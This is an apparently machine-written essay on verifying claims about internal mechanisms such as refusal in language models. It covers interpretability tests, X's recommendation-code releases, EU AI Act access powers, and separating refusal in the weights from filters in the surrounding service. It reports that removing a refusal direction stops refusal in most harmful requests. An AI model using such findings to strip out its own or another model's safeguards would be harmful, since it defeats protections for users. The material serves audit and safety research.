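# Verifying claimed internal mechanisms in neural networks from source code and weights

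## What is being claimed, and what a language model consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of what the public hears from the field concerns a network's parts, such as a claim that a model contains a component that stops harmful output. Verifying such a claim means checking it against what the network consists of, which is the source code that runs it and the weights, the numbers it learned in training.

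The claim about harmful output can mean several things. At its weakest it only reports behaviour: people ask for help with a crime and the model declines. Or it may mean that the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for one particular input, differ between harmful requests and harmless ones. A bolder reader will take it to say that altering some part of the network alters how often the model refuses. The word "component" invites the boldest reading of all, on which one separable part does this job, does no other, and has no substitute. (There is also a reading on which the component is a filter in the surrounding software and sits outside the network altogether.)

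*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate how much these readings differ. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. That result does not yet establish that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal).

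Published work often doesn't distinguish between such readings. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with what the method behind each could establish, and found that 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. Language models did most of the labeling and agreed only moderately about the wording, so the figure is best treated as roughly half. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The study's codebook places "encodes" among the strongest claims, while the checklist at the end of the same paper classifies "X encodes Y" as mere association. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A tester therefore has to choose which claim to test, which requires some idea of what a language model contains.

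### From text to the next token

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The network then keeps one running vector per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Nearly all current chatbots use the transformer, an architecture that stacks many layers of the same design, each with two kinds of components. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

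Attention heads move information between positions. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for that position and every earlier one, $s$, it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The fit between query and key sets how much of each value the head brings over:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its share, sums the results, multiplies the sum by a further matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. This lets a head at the last word of a request retrieve information stored at a verb several words back.

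The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned vectors, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

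Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after $L$ layers is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the initial lookup and each later term is what one attention module or MLP layer added. (The attention term is itself a sum over heads.) Much of the experimental work in this field rests on that sum. Because each contribution is a separate term, a researcher can take one out, or swap in the same term from a different input, and let the rest of the network run. The terms are not independent, though. Each one depends on everything that earlier layers wrote, so taking one out also changes what later layers compute.

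After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A standard transformer has no part that can shut off its output. At every step it computes a score for every token, and it produces a refusal token by token like any other text. So a component inside the network can "stop" harmful output, as in the opening claim, only by shifting the scores towards the tokens that begin a refusal.

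### Model code, weights and activations

"The model" can mean the code, the weights, or the activations. The code defines the architecture, such as the number of layers, the number of heads in each layer, and what each matrix multiplies. The weights are the numbers in those matrices. The activations are the values the network computes while it processes an input, so they exist only during that run and change with the input. The code for Pythia-160m, a small research model, specifies 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total, but not what any of those heads does.

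The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training software runs the network on a stretch of text and compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token. It then works out how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process a huge number of times. Chatbot developers then train the network further on conversations, including some in which the desired response to a harmful request is a refusal. Nobody writes a rule of the form "if the request is harmful, decline". Barez and colleagues describe this as people specifying how models learn but not what they learn.

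The recipe determines the result only loosely. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in the random seed. The task was to name the indirect object of a sentence, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and all ten networks got 91 to 99% of cases right. To find the heads that carried the answer, the researchers copied in head outputs from a sentence with a different answer and counted how often the network switched to that answer. They considered a set of heads sufficient if the network switched more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two of the networks. Four networks needed two heads and three needed three. In the last network, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

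So models with the same code and nearly the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. The mechanism can also change during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the smallest set they found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100%. A verdict about mechanism therefore applies only to one file of weights, and a later release of the same product needs a new test.

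### A testable sense of "discrete"

The strongest reading of the opening claim is that the model has a discrete mechanism for refusal. This is testable if it means that the mechanism sits in few components, that removing it leaves other abilities intact, and that nothing else then takes over its function. A mechanism may meet only some of these conditions.

A claim that "few" components suffice should state the number, the unit, and the threshold for success, since the count depends on that threshold. He and colleagues distinguish between showing that at most three heads suffice, which takes a single example, and showing that no smaller set does, which requires ruling out every smaller set. In the chatbots they audited, ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

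The unit is harder to specify. Networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which a property such as harmfulness varies. A single direction that governs refusal is compact in activation space, but dozens of attention heads and MLP layers may each add a little along it, so finding it does not show that the mechanism sits in few parts of the network. Barez and colleagues add that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

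Removing an attention head can also affect other abilities, so *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) defines a head's selectivity as the damage that removing it does to the target task, minus the largest damage to any comparison task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, which corresponds to dividing the probability by about 6.5. The worst-hit comparison task lost 0.486. The selectivity was therefore about 1.39, which is fairly high, though the removal still affected more than the target task. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six prompt families, 13 had a cleanly selective set of five heads.

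Any such score depends on how well the comparison tasks are chosen. One Qwen head looked specific to arithmetic until wider tests of generated text showed that removing it also did damage outside arithmetic. For refusal, the obvious comparisons are factual questions and ordinary instructions. A fair test would also include harmless requests that mention dangerous things, since a part that handles dangerous topics could be mistaken for one that handles refusal.

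The last condition, that nothing takes over when a component is removed, is the easiest to forget. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list redundant pathways among the field's standard pitfalls, because networks may contain routes that compensate for an ablation, the removal of a component's contribution. This can happen within a single run, since later layers read a residual stream that lacks the contribution and respond differently. If an ablation has little effect, the component may do little, or it may do a lot while other parts compensate for its removal. Lan and colleagues recommend several ablations in different combinations, which helps because removing two parts together can abolish a behaviour that survives the removal of either one alone.

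### Six claims of increasing strength

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience for a set of principles about what one may infer from which evidence. Their central distinctions are between information that is present and information the system uses, between a part that matters and the role it plays, and between the roles of single parts and their organisation. Applied to refusal and put in order of strength, they give a ladder:

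1. The behaviour occurs. The model refuses harmful requests.
2. The information is present. Activations somewhere in the network distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
3. A component affects the behaviour. Altering it alters the refusal rate.
4. It does so because of that information. What the component contributes to refusal depends on whether the request is harmful.
5. Its operation is known: what it takes in, what it computes, what it passes on.
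6. Its place is known: which components feed it, which act on its output, and which can stand in for it.

Hu and colleagues do not require a fixed order, and a study may well start in the middle. The order is useful because people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next, and in each case there are examples where the first claim holds but the next does not.

A model can refuse harmful requests without representing harm internally. It might react to the word "bomb", and so also refuse a request for a bath bomb recipe. More examples of the same behaviour may not reveal the mechanism, as He and colleagues show with two small artificial networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain. Both have the same input–output relationship at the moment of response, so no number of input–output trials at that moment can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes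 them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The presence of information in a network does not show that the network uses it. In human vision, an object's category can be decoded from activity across large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Hu and colleagues report that language models can similarly represent linguistic properties that their task does not require. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, will detect harmfulness in many places where no later computation depends on it.

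Intuition misleads most when we go from "this part affects the behaviour" to "it does so because of this information". Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying it caused a deficit from which they recovered. The sudden silencing had upset circuits downstream, so the disruption did not show what the region itself contributed. Setting an attention head to zero can upset later layers in a similar way.

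The leading head in Quirke's study of clock-time heads in a language model carried general context from the prompt, although the first tests suggested that it signalled whether to add or subtract. In those tests, information about the task was readable at the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's original activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in the control, where the activations came from a problem that required the same computation as the target, so the difference in operation did not explain the increase.

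Even if a component affects refusal because of harmfulness, how it does so is still open. It might detect harm directly, pass on a result computed in earlier layers, or suppress the compliant answer the model would otherwise give. Removing the component would reduce refusal in all three cases. Hu and colleagues advise working out where these accounts differ on the position and layer at which the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not.

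Even a correct account of what each part does can leave out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues' clearest example comes from mice that plan a movement and then wait for a signal. Both hemispheres of a motor area hold the plan. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each hemisphere can hold the plan alone and restore the other. Describing either hemisphere by itself, or silencing only one, would not reveal this.

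Hu and colleagues give two further cautions that apply at every level. First, results depend on the measure used, so a finding that vanishes under another reasonable measure is weak. Second, the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis. In one study of prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about the task from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. Similarly, a search for a "refusal neuron" could find nothing in a network that has a definite refusal mechanism.

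### Stating a claim before testing it

Lan and colleagues report that, without agreed terms, two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. Only a third paper established that each was partly right and that their methods had made the two accounts impossible to compare.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim can be refuted only if it names a part whose causal role is stable, predicts what intervening on that part will do, and states which results would count for or against it. Published findings often fall short of this. In some, intervening on the supposed feature changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but fails on a similar one. In others, several different features change the same behaviour, and nothing shows which is the right one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability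 Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found no falsifiability tests in a small, hand-picked sample of ten well-known papers, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Whatever the true rate, they sensibly recommend that authors state the assumptions behind a causal claim and, for any they cannot test, say what finding would count against it. Claims from activation patching, which copies activations between runs, typically depend on the assumptions that the named components cover every causal route to the behaviour and that the intervention does not activate a normally inactive parallel route.

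The statement should specify what the component computes, on which input positions or tokens, and what it contributes downstream, following the template for hypotheses in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). It should also specify the range of inputs it covers. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

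Researchers should write down their thresholds before testing a claim. He and colleagues found that researchers who simply read a claim off an estimate from 100 prompts would assert a claim that is false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. For their own audits of chatbots, they registered the claims, thresholds and candidate components in advance. One registered claim was that there is a direction whose removal stops refusal for more than 90% of harmful requests. It passed in all five models that refused most harmful requests to begin with. The claim is modest because it doesn't specify how many components write along that direction or what else depends on it.

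The table shows such a form filled in for the strongest reading of the opening claim. The numbers and the choice of three heads are illustrative. A response counts as a refusal if it has a refusal phrase near the start, which is the test He and colleagues used.

| Item | Entry for "this model contains a component that stops harmful output" |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model refuses: a refusal phrase appears among the first 12 tokens of its response. It does so for at least 80% of the harmful requests and at most 5% of the harmless ones. |
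| Inputs | Single requests in English, in the model's chat format. Each harmful request has a harmless partner of similar topic, length and wording. None of them played a part in the search for the component. |
| Component | Three named attention heads, acting at the last token of the request. |
| Operation | The heads collect from earlier positions whether the request is harmful. If it is, they add to the residual stream a vector that raises the scores of tokens that open a refusal. |
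| Predicted effect of removal | Refusal of harmful requests falls below 10%. Accuracy on arithmetic, factual recall and reading falls by less than 2 points. Removing three other heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, changes refusal by less than 5 points. |
| Predicted effect of insertion | Copying the heads' outputs from a harmful request into the run on its harmless partner raises refusal above 90%. Copying them from another harmless request leaves it below 10%. |
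| Result that would refute the claim | Any of these predictions fails on the full set of inputs. |

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. Quirke calls a component necessary when removing it reliably damages the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use the word only for the claim that the output on a single input would have been different without the component, and they hold that average effects do not establish this. The form needs only Quirke's weaker sense.

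Different failures support different conclusions. If the heads' outputs from a harmless request trigger refusal just as well, the heads affect refusal for some reason other than harmfulness, and the claim drops from the fourth step of the ladder to the third. If arithmetic fails along with refusal, the heads may still take part in refusing, but the mechanism is not discrete. If insertion works but removal does not, we can still make the smaller claim that these heads can cause a refusal, though the model can also refuse without them.

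## What source code shows and what only the weights hold

Someone checking whether a model contains a refusal mechanism will probably start with the source code, because it is readable, unlike a file of several billion numbers. How much the code helps depends on the kind of restriction. Reading the code works for ordinary software. For example, if a banking app rejects transfers above a limit, some line in its code compares the amount with the limit. Chatbot developers mostly do not write refusal as explicit rules like this.

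### The files of an open model release

Developers of an open model, which anyone can download and run, usually publish the model code, a configuration file, a tokenizer with a chat template, a file of generation settings, and the weights. A restriction on output could be in any of these and would look different in each.

The model code sets out the layers and the order of the calculations. A careful reader would find any restriction a programmer had written into it, such as a line that sets the scores of certain tokens to minus infinity so that the softmax gives them a probability of zero, or a second, smaller network that classifies the request and decides whether the main one gets to answer. According to RepoPilot's *grok-1*, an automatically generated guide to the code for xAI's language model Grok-1, one file defines the architecture and another loads the weights and runs the network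 on a test input. The weights are a separate download, and running the model takes more than 600 gigabytes of GPU memory.

The configuration file supplies the sizes that the code leaves open, such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the longest text the network can process. It can also switch optional parts of the code on or off, so a reader who finds a restriction in the code has to check the configuration before concluding that the restriction runs.

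The tokenizer is the table that converts text to token numbers and back. The model cannot produce a word missing from the table as a single token, but it can usually spell the word out, because most tokenizers include single characters or bytes. The chat template is a short script that wraps the user's message in the format used in training. It can also insert instructions. If the developer supplies no instruction, the template of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adds a line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. A template could also contain an instruction to decline questions about weapons. Anyone could read that instruction in the template, but whether the network would follow it depends on the weights.

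Generation settings control how the software picks each token from the probabilities. They include the maximum response length, the degree of randomness and, optionally, a list of banned tokens. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, a developer can list banned tokens under `bad_words_ids` or `suppress_tokens`, and the software then rules them out at every step. This is the easiest output restriction to verify, because an auditor can look up the listed numbers in the tokenizer and see exactly what the model cannot produce. It is also crude, because it bans strings rather than topics. Banning the word "bomb" would disrupt a recipe for bath bombs but still allow a description of explosives in other words.

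That leaves the weights, which arrive as a set of large arrays, each with a name and a shape. A typical name is `model.layers.14.mlp.down_proj.weight`. From it one can tell that the array belongs to the MLP in the layer numbered 14, and nothing about what that MLP does. The list of names is still worth reading, because an extra module would normally need arrays of its own, and these would stand out. (Older weight files use a Python format that can carry executable code along with the numbers, so an auditor has to treat such a file as code too. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels.)

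A learned tendency to refuse does not appear in any of the readable files. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run on the same model code. The developers trained the second model further on conversations, which changed its weights, so comparing the two models' code would not reveal the extra training.

### Three networks with the same code

An example with three neurons makes this concrete. The code computes

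$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad s = v \cdot h - 1$$

and refuses if $s$ is above 0. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The input $x$ has two entries. A harmful request is $x = (1,0)$ and a harmless one is $x = (0,1)$. The rows of the matrix $W$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so neurons 1 and 3 respond to the harmful input and neuron 2 to the harmless one.

Networks A, B and C share this code and this $W$, and differ only in $v$, which sets how much each neuron counts towards refusal. The harmful input produces activations $h = (1,0,1)$ in all three. In A, where $v = (2,0,0)$, $s = 2 \cdot 1 - 1 = 1$, so the network refuses. The table gives the same calculation for all three networks, both intact and with one or two neurons set to zero.

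| Network | $v$ | $s$, harmless input | $s$, harmful input | $s$, harmful input, neuron 1 removed | $s$, harmful input, neurons 1 and 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 (refuses) | −1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | (2, 0, 2) | −1 | 3 (refuses) | 1 (refuses) | −1 |

All three programs contain the line that refuses when $s$ is positive. B runs that line on every input but never refuses, because its $v$ is zero and so $s$ is always −1. An explicit refusal step in the code is therefore no evidence that the network refuses anything.

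B also contains information that it does not use. Its first neuron, like A's, is active on the harmful input and inactive on the harmless one, so a probe would detect harmfulness perfectly in both networks.

A and C give the same answers to both inputs, but only A has a discrete mechanism in the sense of the previous section. Removing neuron 1 stops A from refusing. C still refuses without it because neuron 3 does the same job, so a tester who removed one neuron at a time from C would conclude that none of them mattered. The two networks would also give different answers to a milder input such as $x = (0.3, 0)$, where $s$ is −0.4 in A and 0.2 in C, because C refuses at half the signal strength that A needs. These differences all follow from three numbers in $v$ that are not in the code.

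An auditor who has the weights must still read the code to know what the network does. If a programmer changed the last step to "refuse if $s$ is below 0", network A would refuse the harmless request and comply with the harmful one, even though its weights were unchanged. Developers can also build unwanted behaviour into the architecture itself.

Code on its own can settle one important class of claims, those that hold whatever the weights are. Suppose someone says that a network of this design refuses a blank input, $x = (0,0)$. For a blank input $Wx$ is zero for any $W$, so $h$ is zero and $s$ is −1 for any $v$. The claim is false for A, B, C and every other network that this code could run, and we know that without opening a single weight file. In the same way, the code of a standard language model shows that an attention head cannot read from later positions in the text. It can also refute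 the claim that the model has a separate refusal module, if the claim means a module that a programmer put there. It cannot refute the claim that training produced something that works like one. (Researchers have even compiled short programs directly into weights, so that a network follows a rule that no line of its model code contains.)

### The recommendation code of X

In 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published code without weights. The code was supposed to let people check whether the company secretly promotes some posts and holds back others, which users have long argued about. The claim that it does is a claim about an internal mechanism, much like the claim that a chatbot contains something that blocks harmful output.

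Elon Musk, the owner, promised on 10 January to release within seven days all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see, and to repeat this every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. According to the documentation that X published with it, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the network at large. A transformer called Phoenix, adapted from the Grok-1 code, then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it estimates the probability of 15 actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The system combines these into a score:

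$$\text{score} = \sum_i c_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

X calls the numbers $c_i$ weights, but they are coefficients in a formula, not the network's learned weights. The coefficients are positive for actions such as liking and reposting, and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. Before scoring, filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts with words the user has muted and posts from blocked accounts. After scoring, another filter removes spam and violent content.

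Some of this is informative. The filters are rules programmers wrote that anyone can read. The documentation also describes a mask inside the transformer that stops candidate posts from attending to one another, so a post's score does not depend on the others in its batch. If the code implements that mask correctly, the claim holds for any weights, like the claim about the blank input. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) also mentions that the system filters out posts more than a day old.

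The release left out almost everything that determines how a particular post fares. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, searched the repository and found no trained weights, training data or coefficient values. It also found no documentation of how the system ranks advertisements, although Musk's promise had covered advertisements. The company described the code as representative of its internal model except for some "specific scaling optimizations", so outsiders could not assume that it exactly matched the live system. Engadget reports that X withheld the coefficients "for security reasons". The company had included them in 2023, when it first published part of its ranking code. At that time, a reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets.

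The same published formula can rank two posts in either order, depending on its coefficients. In an invented example, a user will like post P with probability 0.30 and report it with probability 0.01, and will like post Q with probability 0.15 and report it with probability 0. Liking has a coefficient of 1. If reporting has a coefficient of −10, P scores 0.20 and ranks above Q, which scores 0.15. If reporting has a coefficient of −100, P scores −0.70 and ranks below Q.

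Even with the coefficients, outsiders could not have calculated a score, because they lacked the weights of Phoenix, the model that produces the probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who builds simulations of social networks, could not reproduce X's system from the release. "We have the code to run the algorithm", he told Engadget, but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may be biased regardless of how the surrounding code treats its predictions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted". He objected mainly to the suggestion that outsiders could use the code for auditing or oversight, which he thinks they cannot do.

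The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the 2023 formula already included a predicted probability of negative feedback. Lazzaroni therefore also overstates the contrast between the old and new systems by describing the older one as hard-coded, with a score that programmers calculated from actual counts of likes, shares and replies. X says that in 2026 it removed the hand-written features and most of the rules of thumb, and left the transformer to judge relevance. Thickstun's point about this shift seems to me the most serious one, because it also applies inside the company. As decisions move into a trained network, X's own engineers become less able to see how the system makes them. Access to the weights is necessary for studying such a network, but not sufficient.

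In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, and that such preferences are now in the trained model. He argues that nobody had to program them, because the model learned from likes, replies and reposts to show content that attracts attention, and populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of attention through outrage. This is a plausible prediction about what such training produces, but Wiedemann could not check it against Phoenix's weights, which were not released. For the same reason, X cannot use the published code to show that he is wrong.

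Musk defended the release by saying that the algorithm is "dumb" and needs massive improvement, but that the public can at least watch the company work on it, which no other social network allows. Engadget agrees that X is the only major network to have published parts of its recommendation system. X also has a reasonable case for withholding some numbers, because people who know the exact coefficients can design posts to exploit them. That argument is weaker for the training data and the weights of Phoenix, which are harder to use that way, though publishing the data would raise obvious privacy problems.

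The first update listed in the documentation came on 15 May, nearly four months after the release instead of four weeks. This time X (2026) included trained weights, but for a "mini" version of Phoenix with two layers and four attention heads, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. It also added a script that runs the whole sequence from retrieval to ranking, a set of classifiers for spam and policy violations, and code that places advertisements in the feed. Researchers could now run and experiment on a ranking model of this design. But since even a new random seed can change the mechanism a model learns, a result from the two-layer model is poor evidence about a larger one that X trained separately.

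The rest of the May code also had gaps. The software developer Björn Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, reports that the Rust code lacks the files needed to build it. The code refers to more than sixty named parameters, including `FAVORITE_WEIGHT` and `REPORT_WEIGHT`, but the module that should contain their values is missing. A reader can see where the system applies the coefficient for reports, but not its value.

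The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matches what runs on X's servers. Such a check would address the concern that the public code differs from the live code. For Phoenix, the reviewers would also have to establish which weight file the servers load, because A, B and C would all pass the code check.

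On 13 August X published the code that affects a post's visibility in the feed, along with a tool that shows people which labels the company has attached to their account or posts. It tested the tool on a random group of accounts at least a year old. X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach and whether the system is fair (Social Media Today, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). Musk added that the company was looking for criticism that would improve its recommendations (Onyx Digital Intelligence, *Excluded to reduce gameability*, 2026).

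This release went much further. An anonymous guide to it, *What's missing* (2026), lists the scoring coefficients as published. The items it lists as still withheld include Phoenix's live weights, the advertising auction and several severity cutoffs, which X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. The guide is a weak source, but its account fits the pattern of the earlier releases. Coefficients also go out of date. Writing about the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change them often and that the company had already altered its published file once.

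Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, suggested that users give the source code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects the visibility of their posts. This could work well for labels and written rules. If a post carries a label and the code demotes posts with that label, the language model can find the explanation. But if a post did badly because Phoenix predicted that few people would like it, the language model has only the formula, and any more specific reason it gives is a guess.

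### What EU law lets authorities inspect

Companies decide what to publish, but authorities in the European Union can demand access. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate provisions for high-risk systems, such as some used in law enforcement or border control, and for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots.

National market surveillance authorities inspect high-risk systems. *Article 74* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as their tasks require it. Under paragraph 13, they can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation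 have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Neither paragraph mentions weights. An authority that wanted them would have to argue that "source code" or "documentation" covers them, which is not obvious from the ordinary meaning of those words. Asking for source code last makes sense for conventional software, where the code reveals more than anything else a company has. With a trained network, an authority could satisfy both conditions, obtain the code, and have only the equivalent of $s = v \cdot h - 1$ with no value for $v$. It would probably have learned more about the system's behaviour from the tests it had already run.

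The Commission and its AI Office are responsible for general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model if the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Paragraph 3 allows the Commission to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Paragraph 3 does not name weights either, though "further appropriate technical means" could include them.

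In July 2026, the Commission set out how these evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Article 2(2) names model weights, along with APIs, internal access, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

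Each item on that list allows different tests of a claim about mechanism. Evaluators can use an API to measure how often a model refuses, and on which requests. With the source code, they can establish the architecture and find any rule that a programmer wrote. With the weights, they can run the model themselves if they have enough machines, though access to the provider's infrastructure may be more practical for a model as large as Grok-1 (600 gigabytes). Access to the infrastructure also helps them find out which weights the live service uses, and which filters and system prompts surround the model. The power to inspect and modify the system state, on a natural reading, covers recording activations, ablation and activation patching, which are the experiments that distinguish A from C.

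The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, which matter for tests that need many runs. It can make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It can appoint independent experts, and must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence.

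The regulation does not grant this access automatically. A request "may include" it, and the Commission must specify the means and conditions in a decision for each case. The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An API is normally enough to measure how often a model refuses, but evaluators checking a provider's account of why it refuses would have good grounds to ask for the weights, or for the right to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs.

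## Whether the restriction is in the model or in the software around it

When a chatbot declines a request, the user sees the result of a whole service, and the network is only one part of it. The claim that a model contains a component that stops harmful output is about the network, so a tester has to show that the network stops the output before looking for the component.

### What can restrict output in a live service

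Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, distinguish restrictions that developers introduce during training, which end up in the weights, from restrictions that operators apply while the model runs. An operator has at least five ways to do this:

- A system prompt, which is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message.
- An input classifier, often a smaller language model, which checks the request and can return a stock refusal before the main network runs.
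- An output classifier, which checks the response and can withhold it, or delete it after the user has begun to read.
- A router, which passes some requests to a different and perhaps more cautious model.
- A server-side filter, such as a list of forbidden words, which rejects the request with an error code.

Several of these can produce the same text. For example, the network may have generated "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" token by token, or a program may have returned it as a fixed string without running the network.

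### Running the weights alone and adding the rest

Investigators can tell whether the restriction is in the model or in the software around it by running the weights without that software, then adding the software back one part at a time and sending the same requests at every stage.

| What the tester runs | If the restriction appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| The weights on the tester's own machine, with no system prompt | The service's prompt, classifiers, router and filters are not needed for it | These weights do not produce it unaided on these requests |
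| The weights with the service's system prompt | The prompt and the weights produce it together | The prompt is not enough |
| The same, plus the input classifier and then the output classifier | The classifier that the tester added last accounts for it | The classifiers do not cover these requests |
| The same, plus the router | The second model accounts for it | Routing is not the cause |
| The live service | An unlisted filter accounts for it, or the service runs different weights | The service does not restrict these requests |

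Weights never run entirely alone, so the tester first has to check the model code, chat template and generation settings for restrictions.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a restriction. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several models from Alibaba's Qwen family 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of them, and two later Qwen3.5 models refused none. But an automated judge gave the later models' answers the maximum average score for pro-government slant. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that Alibaba had lifted the restriction.

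The order in which the tester adds the parts can change the result. Suppose the weights alone refuse 20% of the test requests, and the refusal rate rises to 50% with the system prompt, 50% with the input classifier, and 60% with both. The classifier seems to add 30 percentage points if the tester adds it first but only 10 if the prompt is already there, because the two mostly stop the same requests. With four removable parts there are 16 combinations, and a tester with full access can run them all.

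Outsiders rarely have that access. They can usually run the first and last rows of the table for an open model, but only the last for a closed one. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The published weights, run alone, gave 13 clear refusals to 10,030 questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own chat site. Something other than the published weights alone therefore caused the extra strictness, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was a system prompt, a classifier or a different set of weights.

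### Two Grok incidents

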